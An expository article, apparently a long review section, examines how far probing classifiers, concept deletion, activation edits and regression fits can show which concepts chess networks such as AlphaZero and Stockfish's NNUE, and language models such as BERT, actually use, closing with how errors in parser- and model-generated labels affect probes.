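A simpler approach is to train a network on a task for which the property is useless. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) did this with language in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained sentence encoders, which are much simpler than today's large language models, to classify whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither.

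The researchers kept only the training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense could not help a network choose among the three answers. That left 69,652 of 392,702 pairs. They did the same for whether the subject was singular or plural, and for whether the object was. For comparison, they trained other networks on equally large samples of the ordinary data. They then probed all the networks on separate sentences in which the property did vary.

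These are probe accuracies for one of the encoders, with chance at 50 percent:

| Property | Ordinary data | Property held constant | Ordinary data, no pretrained words | Property held constant, no pretrained words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The probes did almost equally well whether or not the property could help with the task. If a probe can read tense with 83 percent accuracy from a network when tense is useless for its task, the same score on another network can't show that that network uses tense.

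The last two columns show where most of the information came from. The first networks started with word representations from earlier training on text. When networks started with random representations instead, accuracy dropped by 10 to 20 points, but it stayed above chance and was still about the same with and without the restriction.

The rules the researchers used to identify tense agreed with the probing labels for only 89 percent of sentences, so the restriction probably left in some present-tense sentences. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. The network took two strings of the letters *a* and *b* and predicted whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random place after the first letter in half the strings, regardless of the answer. The network solved the task with 100 percent accuracy. A probe detected whether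 a string contained a *c*, with 90.3 percent accuracy, compared with 50.2 percent for always giving the more common answer.

This is a clear case of a property that a probe can read but the task doesn't need. It doesn't show that training taught the network to detect *c*, since an untrained encoder might also pass that information on. Encoders with as few as 10 units did the task as well as those with 600, but the probes recovered less about *c* from the smaller ones.

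AlphaZero's layers are far larger than these encoders, so they have plenty of room for facts about the board that no later computation uses. Chess networks therefore probably encode some concepts that a probe can read but the network doesn't use, although the experiments on sentences can't show which ones.

### Good play where the probe fails

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one, since a network can't use information it doesn't have. But a failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing. In one experiment, they trained the artificial-task network to prevent a classifier from detecting the letter *c*. The classifier's accuracy fell to 47.8 percent, about what guessing would give, but a new classifier trained on the same network's activations reached 95.3 percent. Chess networks aren't trained to hide king safety, but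 they could still store it in a form that a sparse linear probe can't read.

Good play can also come from something other than the concept, such as the search in the Hex tests or a collection of approximate rules. In the discussion of *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a post about the Go program Leela Zero, one commenter points to positions where the program fails to detect that a large group of stones has only one liberty (adjacent empty point) left, which the opponent can fill to capture the group. The commenter infers that such networks learn a collection of rules of thumb that almost always work, rather than a general method for counting liberties. If so, a probe for the exact number of liberties could do badly even though the network usually defends its groups correctly.

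Positions in which the concept and the rule of thumb recommend different moves could show which one a network has learned. For example, White might fill one cell of a black bridge and threaten to win elsewhere with the same stone. If Black's connection no longer depends on the bridge, Black should give it up and stop the other threat. A network that has learned only to answer every intrusion into a bridge would lose this game, even if it passed all 100 original bridge tests.

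## Does probe accuracy show how much a concept matters for play?

A direct way to measure a concept's importance is to train a network without it and see how much worse the network plays. Pálsson and Björnsson did this with NNUE, Stockfish's neural network, and found that the loss in strength was only moderately related to how well probes could detect each concept.

### Retraining Stockfish without a concept

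*Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson's doctoral thesis (2024), describes training the network of Stockfish 15.1 from scratch seven times, once on all positions and six times without the positions that show a particular concept. Whenever the training program drew a position with the excluded concept, it discarded that position and drew another until it had a full batch of 16,384. Training one network took about 12 hours on a single graphics card.

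Each restricted network then played 9,000 games against the regular one, with 3,000 games at each of three search depths:

| Hidden concept | True when | Score | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair | Only one side has two bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair | Only one side has two rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Knight pair | Only one side has two knights | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
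| Opposite-coloured bishops | Each side has one bishop, on different colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The order largely agrees with what chess books teach. The researchers had picked five pawns on dark squares as a useless concept, and the loss for it is within the margin of error of zero. The rook pair and the knight pair are too close to rank.

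To check what the retraining had changed, the researchers estimated the piece values each network had learned. The network trained without queen advantages valued a queen about half a pawn less than the regular network did. The network trained without the bishop pair undervalued the second bishop, but the one trained without the knight pair overvalued the second knight.

### Comparing probe accuracy with Elo

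The researchers then probed the regular network, the restricted ones and an untrained one, using a million positions from games on Lichess, an online chess site. They probed after the second layer, because the network then splits into eight branches for different numbers of pieces. They tried a linear probe, a set of decision trees and a small neural network with two hidden layers.

Probes were most accurate for queen advantage and least accurate for five pawns on dark squares, as one would hope if accuracy reflected importance. But they were almost equally accurate for the bishop pair and the knight pair, even though hiding the bishop pair lowered Elo about twice as much as hiding the knight pair. This is probably because both labels follow from the piece counts in the same way, so they are about equally hard to compute, even though bishops work better together than knights.

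These are the correlations between Elo loss and three measures based on probes:

| Measure | Linear probe | Decision trees | Neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the regular network | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Drop in accuracy after retraining without the concept | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Gain in accuracy over an untrained network | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Despite the correlation of 0.69, the linear probe's accuracy predicts Elo loss only slightly better than guessing the average. Pálsson and Björnsson also predicted each concept's Elo loss from a line fitted to the other five. Predictions based on the linear probe's accuracy were off by 9.6 points on average, compared with 10.2 for guessing the average loss of the other five. Using the neural probe's accuracy lowers the error to 8.8, and using the drop in that accuracy after retraining lowers it to 3.7.

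The drop after retraining is therefore the best of the three measures, but it saves little work, because researchers who have already retrained the network can let it play and measure the Elo loss directly.

Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network made the correlations slightly worse, and the researchers conclude that this baseline wasn't helpful. This result is not evidence against using the baseline to find out what training added, because a network can learn something that hardly affects its results, and a probe may already be able to read an important concept before training.

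### How much can six concepts show?

With only six concepts, the correlations are very uncertain. A standard 95 percent confidence interval around 0.69 runs from about −0.28 to 0.96, and the one around 0.92 runs from about 0.43 to 0.99. The difference between 0.69 and 0.73 is therefore no reason to prefer neural probes. The comparison of the bishop and knight pairs is more convincing, because the 11.7 Elo gap is well outside the margins of error. However, those margins cover only chance variation in game results. The researchers report one network per concept, so part of the gap could come from chance differences between training runs.

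The concepts are also much simpler than Stockfish's evaluation terms. Four of the six depend only on which pieces are on the board, and the other two also depend on the colours of the squares those pieces stand on. It would be hard to hide king safety this way, since every position has a king-safety score. Researchers could leave out all positions with a strong attack, but that would also remove many of the sacrifices and checkmates the network needs to learn from.

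Some of the Elo loss may also come from removing correlated concepts along with the hidden one. A player with the only queen is often far ahead in material, so the network trained without queen advantage was also trained on fewer lopsided positions.

A network can still represent a concept when positions that show it are hidden during training. For the less important concepts, probes were about as accurate on the restricted network as on the regular one. A network that has never seen a position where only one side has a queen can still learn to detect queens from positions where both sides have one. The experiment therefore measures how much the network gains from training on the hidden positions, which may differ from how much it uses the concept when it evaluates them.

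Elo loss also depends on how often a concept comes up. Suppose that not understanding a concept lowers a player's expected score by 10 percentage points in the games where it matters. The loss is about 70 Elo points if the concept matters in every game, and about 14 if it matters in one game out of five. A network may therefore rely heavily on a rare concept even though not understanding it would lower the network's Elo only slightly.

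NNUE is small and shallow compared with AlphaZero's network, and it plays with a deep search that can make up for errors in its evaluation. Probe accuracy is probably an unreliable guide to how much a concept matters for play in larger networks too, but the particular correlations may not hold there.

### When a linear probe loses sight of the queen

Pálsson and Björnsson also trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. The input was a chess position written as 768 zeros and ones, and the narrowest layer had 32 activations. The autoencoder reproduced 99.73 percent of the input correctly. If that figure refers to individual entries, about two of the 768 were wrong in an average position, about as many as one misplaced piece would cause.

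During training, they repeatedly probed the narrow layer and the output for two facts: whether White had a queen, and whether it stood on its starting square. The linear probe's accuracy on the narrow layer rose, levelled off and then fell, while its accuracy on the output kept rising or stayed at 100 percent. The autoencoder computes its output entirely from the narrow layer's 32 activations, so they must have contained the information. The neural probe followed the trend correctly.

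For example, suppose that half the positions have a white queen. Early in training, one activation is high when there is a queen and low when there isn't, except in 10 percent of positions, so a linear probe on it is 90 percent accurate. Later, the activation is always 1 without a queen, and either 0 or 2 with one, equally often. A probe that can test whether the activation differs from 1 is now always right, but a linear probe can only use a cutoff. With a cutoff of 1.5, for example, it misses the queens in positions where the activation is 0, and its accuracy falls to 75 percent.

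### Simple or powerful probes?

The autoencoder result supports using powerful probes, since the linear probe missed information that was there. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) describes another argument for them. If the goal is to estimate how much information a layer has about a concept, a more accurate probe gives a better estimate, however complex it is.

Supporters of simple probes reply that a powerful probe can compute a concept on its own from the positions of the pieces. With enough training data, it could reach 100 percent accuracy whether or not the concept is useful for play.

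The two sides are partly answering different questions. A powerful probe tests whether the information is still in the layer, and a linear probe tests whether the next weighted sum in the network could use it directly. Pálsson and Björnsson's preference for neural probes makes sense for a small network that has to compress the position, because the information that survives may indicate what was useful during training. AlphaZero's layers are much larger, so it probably has much less need to discard information, and a powerful probe's accuracy should be weaker evidence of a concept's importance.

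### Deleting a concept from the activations

Amnesic probing is a cheaper alternative to retraining. It deletes a probe's direction from a trained network's activations, as in the erasure experiments of Kumar and colleagues, and measures how the network's output changes. If *w* is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and *a* is the vector of activations, the deletion is

*a*′ = *a* − (*w* · *a*)*w*.

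With *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *a* = (2, 1), the probe's weighted sum is 2 and the new activations are (0.8, −0.6). Their weighted sum is 0, as it would be for any other position after the deletion. Elazar and colleagues repeated the deletion with new probes until a new probe did hardly better than always giving the most common answer.

They tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, it was right about 94 percent of the time. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions:

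| Deleted property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Basic parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Types of names | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

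A probe was 85 percent accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, but deleting this information didn't make BERT worse at predicting words. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deleting a property hurt BERT's predictions.

The random control matters most for grammatical relations. Deleting them sharply reduced accuracy, but the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and random deletion did nearly as much damage. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, accuracy was 4.67 percent after either deletion. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but by their own criterion this result gives no evidence of that for hidden words. The evidence for parts of speech is much stronger.

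Another control restores the deleted property as an explicit label and retrains only the part of the model after the deletion. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop. Accuracy recovered for most properties but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so deleting those had also removed other information. If a probe relies on correlated features, deleting its directions can do the same, even when there are far fewer of them.

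Amnesic probing can also miss a concept the network uses. The deletion removes only the information that a weighted sum can extract, and later layers may rebuild the concept from what remains. After Elazar and colleagues deleted basic parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 percentage points. In a chess network, deleting mobility from an early layer would leave information about where the pieces are, and the next layers could use it to count the attacked squares again. If play didn't change, that would be only weak evidence that mobility is unimportant.

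The effect of deleting a concept also depends on the layer. Deleting phrase boundaries after BERT's last layer didn't reduce its accuracy at predicting hidden words, but deleting them from some middle layers did. The network may already have used a concept by the layer where researchers delete it.

### Editing the board inside a chess network

Researchers can also change a concept instead of deleting it. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tried this on a 12-layer language model trained only on lists of chess moves. They trained linear probes to tell what stood on each square. They then took the piece the model was most likely to move and "removed" it by subtracting the probe's weight direction for that piece on that square from the activations.

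If the edit works, the model should choose moves that are legal without that piece. On average, the edited model gave such moves 88.8 percent of its probability. The article calls the rounded figure a success rate, but the unedited model already gave them 41.0 percent, since many of its moves were legal with or without the piece. The edit therefore shifted about four fifths of the remaining 59.0 percent from illegal moves to legal ones.

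Random changes of the same size left the model's first choice unchanged 98.75 percent of the time, so the effect depended on the probe's direction. Edits based on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split activations into separate features without labels, did barely better than no edit.

Edits to a model's activations can be specific. For example, after 1.e4 d5, the model assigned a probability of 75.8 percent to capturing the pawn on d5. Davis and colleagues then changed the activations as if Black's pawns stood on d7 and e5 instead of e7 and d5, which would leave White's e-pawn with no legal move. After the edit, the model assigned a probability of 76 percent to moving the d-pawn.

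This is good evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. But the probe reads where pieces stand, which the model needs to make legal moves. King safety affects which legal move is best, so the same test wouldn't work for it. The edits also came no later than about the ninth move of a game.

### Edits with Stockfish's terms

Sandmann and colleagues ran the closest test with engine terms, steering Leela in a way that made it solve more puzzles. They found their steering directions without probes. For a term such as threats, they calculated how a layer's activations would have to change to make the whole network prefer moves that raise the term, and averaged this change over ordinary positions.

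Steering the network to put less weight on the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 percent of a separate set of puzzles that a middle layer had solved but the final output had got wrong. Reducing the weight on safety helped for all four safety-related concepts tested. In the general set of puzzles, steering also solved 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved before, so it did more than recover solutions the network had already found.

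A direction found this way affects the choice of move by construction, but it may not correspond to anything the network represents as threats. A probe's direction matches the label but may not affect the moves. For example, Nagar and Tan could read whose turn it was perfectly from their tic-tac-toe models. Yet pushing the activations along the direction between X's turn and O's turn never made the model switch to the other player's moves, at any of six layers or any strength tested. Very large random changes did disrupt the output, so the edits reached the computation. The model may not use this direction, or it may recompute the turn from the prompt.

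*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-reasoning model, uses six kinds of intervention because the effect of any single kind may come from its side effects. No published study seems to have deleted the probe directions for Stockfish's terms from a chess network and measured the Elo loss. Researchers who try this with mobility could compare the loss with that from deleting random directions and directions for an unimportant label, such as having five pawns on dark squares. They should also let the network play without search. If the loss comes from mobility, the network's moves should change much more in positions where the legal moves lead to widely different mobility than in positions where they don't.

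## Can a network's evaluation be written as a weighted sum of engine terms?

Researchers can also compare a network with an engine without looking at activations, by trying to predict the network's output from the engine's terms. If a weighted sum of material, mobility, king safety and so on closely matched the output of AlphaZero's value head, the weights would summarise in chess terms what raises the network's evaluation.

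### Adding terms or computing one value

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) write the handcrafted evaluation of Stockfish 14.1 as a sum of thirteen terms. Each term has a weight of 1 because Stockfish's programmers had already built the scale into it. If a player's king-safety score improves by 30 points, the sum rises by 30 points, regardless of the rest of the board.

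A learned evaluation only has to score the whole position accurately. The last step of AlphaZero's value head is also a weighted sum, but its inputs are learned activations, and training doesn't require any of them to represent king safety or mobility. NNUE, Stockfish's network, is partly additive by design. It adds up a value for each piece on its square, then adds that total directly to the result of several nonlinear layers.

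Fixed weights fail when the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose an open king costs a player little unless enemy pieces are near it. These are invented costs in hundredths of a pawn, with the best additive prediction when the four cases are equally common:

| King | Enemy pieces near | True cost | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltered | No | 0 | −40 |
| Open | No | 20 | 60 |
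| Sheltered | Yes | 20 | 60 |
| Open | Yes | 200 | 160 |

The prediction starts at −40, adds 100 for an open king and 100 for enemy pieces nearby, and is off by 40 in every row. The weight of 100 for an open king is also wrong, because opening the king adds 20 when no enemy pieces are nearby and 180 when they are. No other weights can fix this, because any additive formula that gets the first three rows right predicts 40 in the last.

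The additive formula still has an r² of 0.76, so a formula can fit fairly well even when every prediction is wrong. Its weights also depend on the positions used to fit them. If enemy pieces are near the king in only one position in ten, whether or not the king is open, the best weight for an open king drops from 100 to 36, even though the penalties themselves haven't changed.

Adding a term with a weight of 160 that applies only when both conditions hold would make the formula exact. Stockfish's programmers did something similar when they squared king danger inside the king-safety term. A weighted sum of engine terms can therefore include interactions, but only those a programmer has built into a term.

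### Predicting AlphaZero's value head

McGrath and colleagues fitted this formula to the value head at many points in training:

predicted value = tanh(*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *b*)

The *c*'s are concept values for the position, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, as the value head does. Because the tanh is applied to the whole weighted sum, a concept's effect on the predicted result depends on the values of the other concepts. If a pawn has a weight of 0.2 and a queen 1.8, an extra pawn in an otherwise equal position gives a value of 0.20 and an extra queen gives 0.95. For a player who is already a queen ahead, another pawn adds only 0.02.

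The researchers used 100,000 training positions and minimised the average absolute difference between the prediction and the value head's output. They had found that minimising squared error systematically gave piece values that were too low. They don't explain why, but exchanges in progress may be one reason. Suppose a player has an extra queen in ten positions. The network's value is 0.9 in nine of them and 0 in the tenth, where the opponent is about to recapture. The best single prediction for all ten is the average, 0.81, under squared error and 0.9 under absolute error.

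One version of the experiment used only the differences in the players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens as concepts, and excluded positions where both players had the same pieces. The fitted weights, relative to the weight of a pawn, approached the conventional piece values after 128,000 training steps.

In the other version, the researchers used six of Stockfish 8's terms and divided each by its standard deviation, so that a weight shows the effect of a typical difference in the term. The two publications describe the results somewhat differently:

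| Term | Preprint (2021) | Journal version (2022), three training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Gains weight at 16,000 steps | Differs clearly from zero at 2,000 |
| King safety, threats, mobility | Gain weight from 32,000 steps | Differ clearly from zero after 8,000, rise substantially from 32,000 |
| Space | Low weight, appears late | Differs clearly from zero at 2,000 |
| Imbalance | Small negative weight | Small weight at 32,000, then about zero |

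In both versions, material comes before king safety, threats and mobility. Space moves from among the last terms to among the first, so its place seems to depend on how large a weight must be to count. Part of the general rise in the weights may also have little to do with chess concepts. If an early network gives nearly every position a value close to 0, all the weights have to be small, and they can grow together as training makes the outputs more decisive. The piece values avoid this problem because they are ratios to the weight of a pawn.

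McGrath and colleagues set aside 30,000 positions to test the formula, but neither publication reports its overall fit in the main text. Without that number, it's hard to say whether the weights describe most of AlphaZero's evaluation or only a modest part of it.

### What a regression weight doesn't tell you

The weights would be hard to interpret even if the fit were good, because the terms are correlated. Suppose a network's value depends only on its own measure of material. Stockfish's material score correlates with that measure at 0.9, and its king-safety score at 0.8. If the two scores are otherwise unrelated, they correlate with each other at 0.72. A least-squares fit then gives material a weight of 0.67 and king safety a weight of 0.32. King safety gets almost a third of the total weight even though the network doesn't use it, because it helps correct for the imperfect material score.

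Overlap can also turn a weight negative. If one term has a correlation of 0.9 with the network's value, a second term has a correlation of 0.5, and the two terms have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, the fitted weights are 1.08 and −0.25. The second term gets a negative weight even though it tends to be higher when the network's value is higher. The small negative weight for imbalance in the preprint therefore doesn't mean that AlphaZero prefers the worse side of an imbalance.

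Leaving terms out has a similar effect. The six-term formula omits passed pawns, for example, so the weight on any term that correlates with them can include some of their influence.

The fit also uses only the network's outputs. Two networks that agree on the value of every position would get identical weights, even if only one of them computed a king-safety score along the way. A weight of 0.3 for king safety therefore belongs to the formula that summarises the network, and the network itself may contain no such number.

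### Stockfish's network and the function it replaced

Pálsson and Björnsson chose Stockfish 14.1 because users of that version could switch between the handcrafted evaluation and the network. AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 differ in both search and evaluation, so it is difficult to tell which one causes a disagreement. In Stockfish 14.1, both evaluations work with the same search and score the same positions. The handcrafted evaluation also provides a check on the method, since a linear fit of its terms should recover it completely.

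The researchers drew 100,000 positions from a data set generated by Leela Chess Zero and computed every term and both evaluations without search. Fitting each evaluation with piece counts alone gave roughly the textbook piece values. For knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the network's values were a little below the textbook ones and the handcrafted function's were a little above. In both, the other pieces lost value relative to pawns as the game went on. Fitting with squared errors again gave slightly lower piece values than fitting with absolute errors.

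Next, they fitted all thirteen terms together and divided the r² among them using Shapley values. A term's Shapley value here is the average increase in r² from adding that term, taken over all the orders in which the terms could be added. Two identical terms would share the credit equally, and the thirteen values add up to the r² of the full formula.

| Term | Handcrafted evaluation | Network |
|---|---|---|
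| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| The other seven terms | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Sum | 1.000 | 0.749 |

The sum for the handcrafted evaluation is 1, as it should be. For the network it is about 0.75, but the paper's text says the terms explain less than 50 percent of the variation in the network's evaluation. The two numbers can't describe the same fit, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. By either number, a weighted sum of the terms fails to capture a substantial part of the network's evaluation.

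King safety drops the most in relative terms, to less than a quarter of its handcrafted value. Pálsson and Björnsson also conclude that the network puts less weight on material and more on dynamic concepts such as passed pawns. The conclusion about material depends on the comparison. Material makes up almost the same share of the handcrafted total (57 percent) as of the part of the network's evaluation that the terms explain (55 percent). By the same measure, passed pawns rise from 4.5 to 7 percent and king safety falls from 9 to 2.5 percent, so those two differences depend less on the comparison.

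The "winnable" term shows how misleading a weight can be. It scales down the score in endgames that are hard to win. If it halves a score of 200, its contribution is −100, and if it halves a score of −200, its contribution is +100. Its value depends on the other terms, so it makes little sense to ask what happens when it changes while they stay fixed. In the regression, winnable has a smaller weight for the network than for the handcrafted function, but its Shapley value is higher for the network.

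### Does the network have a different idea of king safety?

The researchers also trained linear probes on the network's input and on its first hidden layer. All the terms were easier to predict from the hidden layer. Accuracy more than quadrupled for winnable but hardly changed for space. Material was easy to predict at every stage of the game, while winnable and passed pawns became easier to predict as the number of pieces fell. Accuracy was generally low for king safety and threats.

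The researchers acknowledge that a low score on a small network could mean that the network has the information but in a form too compressed for a linear probe to read. They therefore looked at positions where the network's evaluation and the handcrafted function's disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. They report that the network was better at evaluating forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote. The handcrafted function often overestimated the danger to a king that a rook or queen could attack immediately, when the attack would achieve little.

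Pálsson and Björnsson conclude from these positions that the network has found another, more effective way to evaluate king safety. The low regression weight, the low probe score and the better judgement in these examples all fit that explanation. But the researchers picked out themes by inspecting positions chosen for extreme disagreement, and they do not report how often each evaluation was right. A deep search of a few thousand such positions could provide that count.

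McGrath and colleagues connected the signs of lookahead in AlphaZero partly to training the network to predict moves. NNUE has no policy head, so it isn't trained to predict moves, but it can still evaluate some tactics. Such training therefore isn't necessary for evaluating those tactics.

### Did the training data make agreement likely?

The first NNUE networks in Stockfish learned from the handcrafted evaluation function they were to replace. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) describes training the network to predict the result of that function after a search of moderate depth. A network trained this way should agree with the handcrafted terms to some extent. Its agreement is therefore weaker evidence that good play requires these concepts than AlphaZero's agreement, because AlphaZero was not trained on Stockfish's scores.

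Training on search scores also makes the network likely to disagree with the handcrafted function about tactical threats. Suppose Black can fork White's king and rook on the next move. The handcrafted function gives the threat a small bonus at most, but the search plays the fork, captures the rook and returns a score about five pawns better for Black. A network trained on that score has to recognise the fork in the original position. Its ability to evaluate forks and promotions without searching could therefore come from the search that produced its training targets, without any new idea about what makes a position good.

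Researchers could separate these explanations with a simple control, fitting the thirteen terms to the handcrafted evaluation after a moderately deep search. If the r² were again about 0.75, lookahead alone could account for a gap as large as the network's. If it were 0.95, the network would differ from the handcrafted evaluation in some other way as well. Pálsson and Björnsson didn't make this comparison.

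It is uncertain how far this applies to version 14.1, because their paper doesn't describe how the developers trained its network. The Leela data set they used for testing appears on a list of training data for Stockfish networks, so the network may have learned from some of the same positions. That could make its evaluations more accurate on those positions than on new ones, but wouldn't by itself make them more similar to the handcrafted evaluations.

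### Dividing up the value of a single position

More recent work lets the weights differ between positions. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, divides an engine's evaluation of one position among the pieces on the board. He converts Stockfish 17.1's score into a winning probability for White and starts from 0.5, the value with only the two kings. Each piece's share is the average change in the probability when that piece joins some selection of the others. With 30 pieces there are about a billion selections, so the program samples up to 10,000 boards. The shares and the starting 0.5 add up to the engine's winning probability, apart from sampling error.

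In one of Spinnato's examples, a mobile white rook contributes 0.56 to White's chances, while a trapped black rook contributes 0.32 to Black's. In another, a white pawn helps Black because it blocks a checkmate. Spinnato also compares Stockfish with Leela in a position that both rate as better for White. Stockfish gives White's rook on f6 a much larger share than Black's queen on h8, while Leela gives them about equal shares.

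Any evaluation can be divided up this way, however strongly the pieces interact, so the shares adding up isn't evidence that the engine calculates its evaluation by adding terms. In the open-king example, the penalty in the last row is 200. Spinnato's method assigns 100 to the open king and 100 to the enemy pieces. But sheltering the king would reduce the penalty by 180, and so would driving the enemy pieces away. As Spinnato warns, a piece's share isn't the effect of removing it. The shares also depend on boards that could never arise in the game. If a board is still illegal after the program changes whose turn it is, the program counts it as a draw.

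In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) define a piece's value as the change in Stockfish 17's evaluation when that piece alone is removed. They computed more than 12 million of these values from grandmaster games and trained networks to predict them. A network given only the piece's type, colour and square was off by 0.78 pawns on average. Adding a summary of the whole board to the input reduced the error to 0.65. For a black bishop on g7, the simpler network predicted a value of about 5.4 pawns in every position. The network with the board summary predicted 4.5 pawns in a position where White's pawns block the bishop and 9.5 in one where the bishop supports an attack.

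Averaging over positions gives general piece values, which Tang and colleagues compare with values from an earlier DeepMind study that used AlphaZero's predictions in much the same way as McGrath and colleagues. Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues (2023), in *On the Value of Chess Squares*, quote another set from games on Lichess. In each case, a pawn is worth 1:

| Method | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
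|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| AlphaZero's predicted results | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Lichess games | 3.16 | 3.28 | 4.93 | 9.82 |
| Removal, Stockfish 17 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

The removal method gives a queen little more than half its usual value. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because Stockfish now ties its score to the chances of winning, so further losses matter less to a player who is already losing. The tanh formula has the same property. With a weight of 0.2 for a pawn and the traditional relative values for the other pieces, removing a rook from an equal position changes the predicted result 3.9 times as much as removing a pawn, and removing a queen changes it 4.8 times as much. These ratios are close to those in the last row. The comparison is only suggestive, because Stockfish's score, unlike tanh, has no upper limit. But it shows that two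 methods can give very different piece values for the same evaluation if one measures the weight inside a formula and the other measures the effect of losing the piece.

### What the sum is good for, and what it may leave out

A weighted sum of engine terms captures part of a network's evaluation. Piece values fitted to AlphaZero, to NNUE and to human games are all close to the traditional ones. Material, passed pawns and a few other terms can often explain roughly why a network prefers White. McGrath and colleagues treat the changing weights as a rough description of AlphaZero's style, which may be enough for comparing two stages of training.

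However, an r² measured across positions can overstate how well the sum would choose moves. Positions differ a lot in material, which is what the sum predicts best. But a player usually chooses between moves that leave the same pieces on the board, so only the other terms can distinguish them. In the Shapley values for NNUE, material, imbalance and winnable account for 0.64 of the variance and the ten positional terms for 0.11. The remaining 0.25 is unexplained, more than twice the positional terms' share. Much of what decides between two quiet moves could therefore lie outside the sum.

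Playing strength also suggests that the network's evaluation is more than a reweighted sum of engine terms. The first network immediately made Stockfish much stronger, even though, as Maharaj and colleagues note, it took about twice as long to evaluate a position. The handcrafted function was already a sum of these terms, tuned over twelve years, so better weights alone seem unlikely to have produced such a gain. Researchers could test this by refitting the thirteen weights to the network's output and playing the resulting sum against both the network and the original handcrafted function.

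## Do labels made by classifiers cause the same problems in language models?

Researchers who probe language models for grammar, toxicity or deception also need a label for every example, and they often get the labels from another program. The labels then contain that program's mistakes, just as labels from Stockfish do. Some are harder to deal with than Stockfish's mistakes, because nobody can read the formula behind a language model's label, and there is often no known fact to check the label against.

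### Grammar from a parser

A dependency parser is a program that links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on and names the relation. In "the cat saw the dog", for example, "dog" depends on "saw" as its object. Many grammar probes don't need a parser's labels because they can use treebanks, which are large collections of sentences annotated by linguists. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes probes trained on the Penn Treebank. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (2022) uses treebanks in several languages and includes a parser only as an upper bound on the probes' performance.

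Parsers supply the labels when no treebank covers the text. *UD-English-CHILDES* (2025), a collection of conversations between children and their parents, has hand-checked annotations for some sentences and labels from the Stanza parser for the rest. On the hand-checked sentences, Stanza assigned both the right link and the right relation to 83.3 percent of the words. It was more accurate on the parents' speech (86.3 percent) than on the children's (81.2 percent).

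If a probe reads the correct grammar from a language model, it will agree with Stanza's labels for about 86 percent of the parents' words and 81 percent of the children's. The language model will seem to represent the grammar of children's words less accurately, although all the errors are in Stanza's labels. A probe that had learned to reproduce those errors would score 100 percent on both.

Even with correct labels, the choice of measure can change which method does better. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) compared a well-known grammar probe with a simple parser of the same size. The parser did better on the usual measure in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the probe did better on another measure.

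### Sentiment and toxicity

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) tests what happens when one language model writes both the training and the test labels. Its system, Laya, is a text classifier rather than a probe, but the problem is the same, since the test can't reveal mistakes that the two sets of labels share. The researchers therefore had a model from a different family relabel all 1,065 test items, and its labels differed from the originals on 37 of them (3.5 percent). On 106 texts about sentiment, Laya matched the original labels 95.3 percent of the time and the new ones 94.3 percent. This could mean that Laya learned some of the original model's labelling patterns, but the difference amounts to about one text.

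The researchers also estimated how much accuracy would fall if 3.5 percent of the training labels were wrong. It would fall by 0.1 points if the errors were random, and by 1.3 points if they were swaps between categories that are easy to confuse. Language models probably make more of these swaps. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025), labels from a language model had about the same overall error rate as artificial noise, but their accuracy varied more from one category to another.

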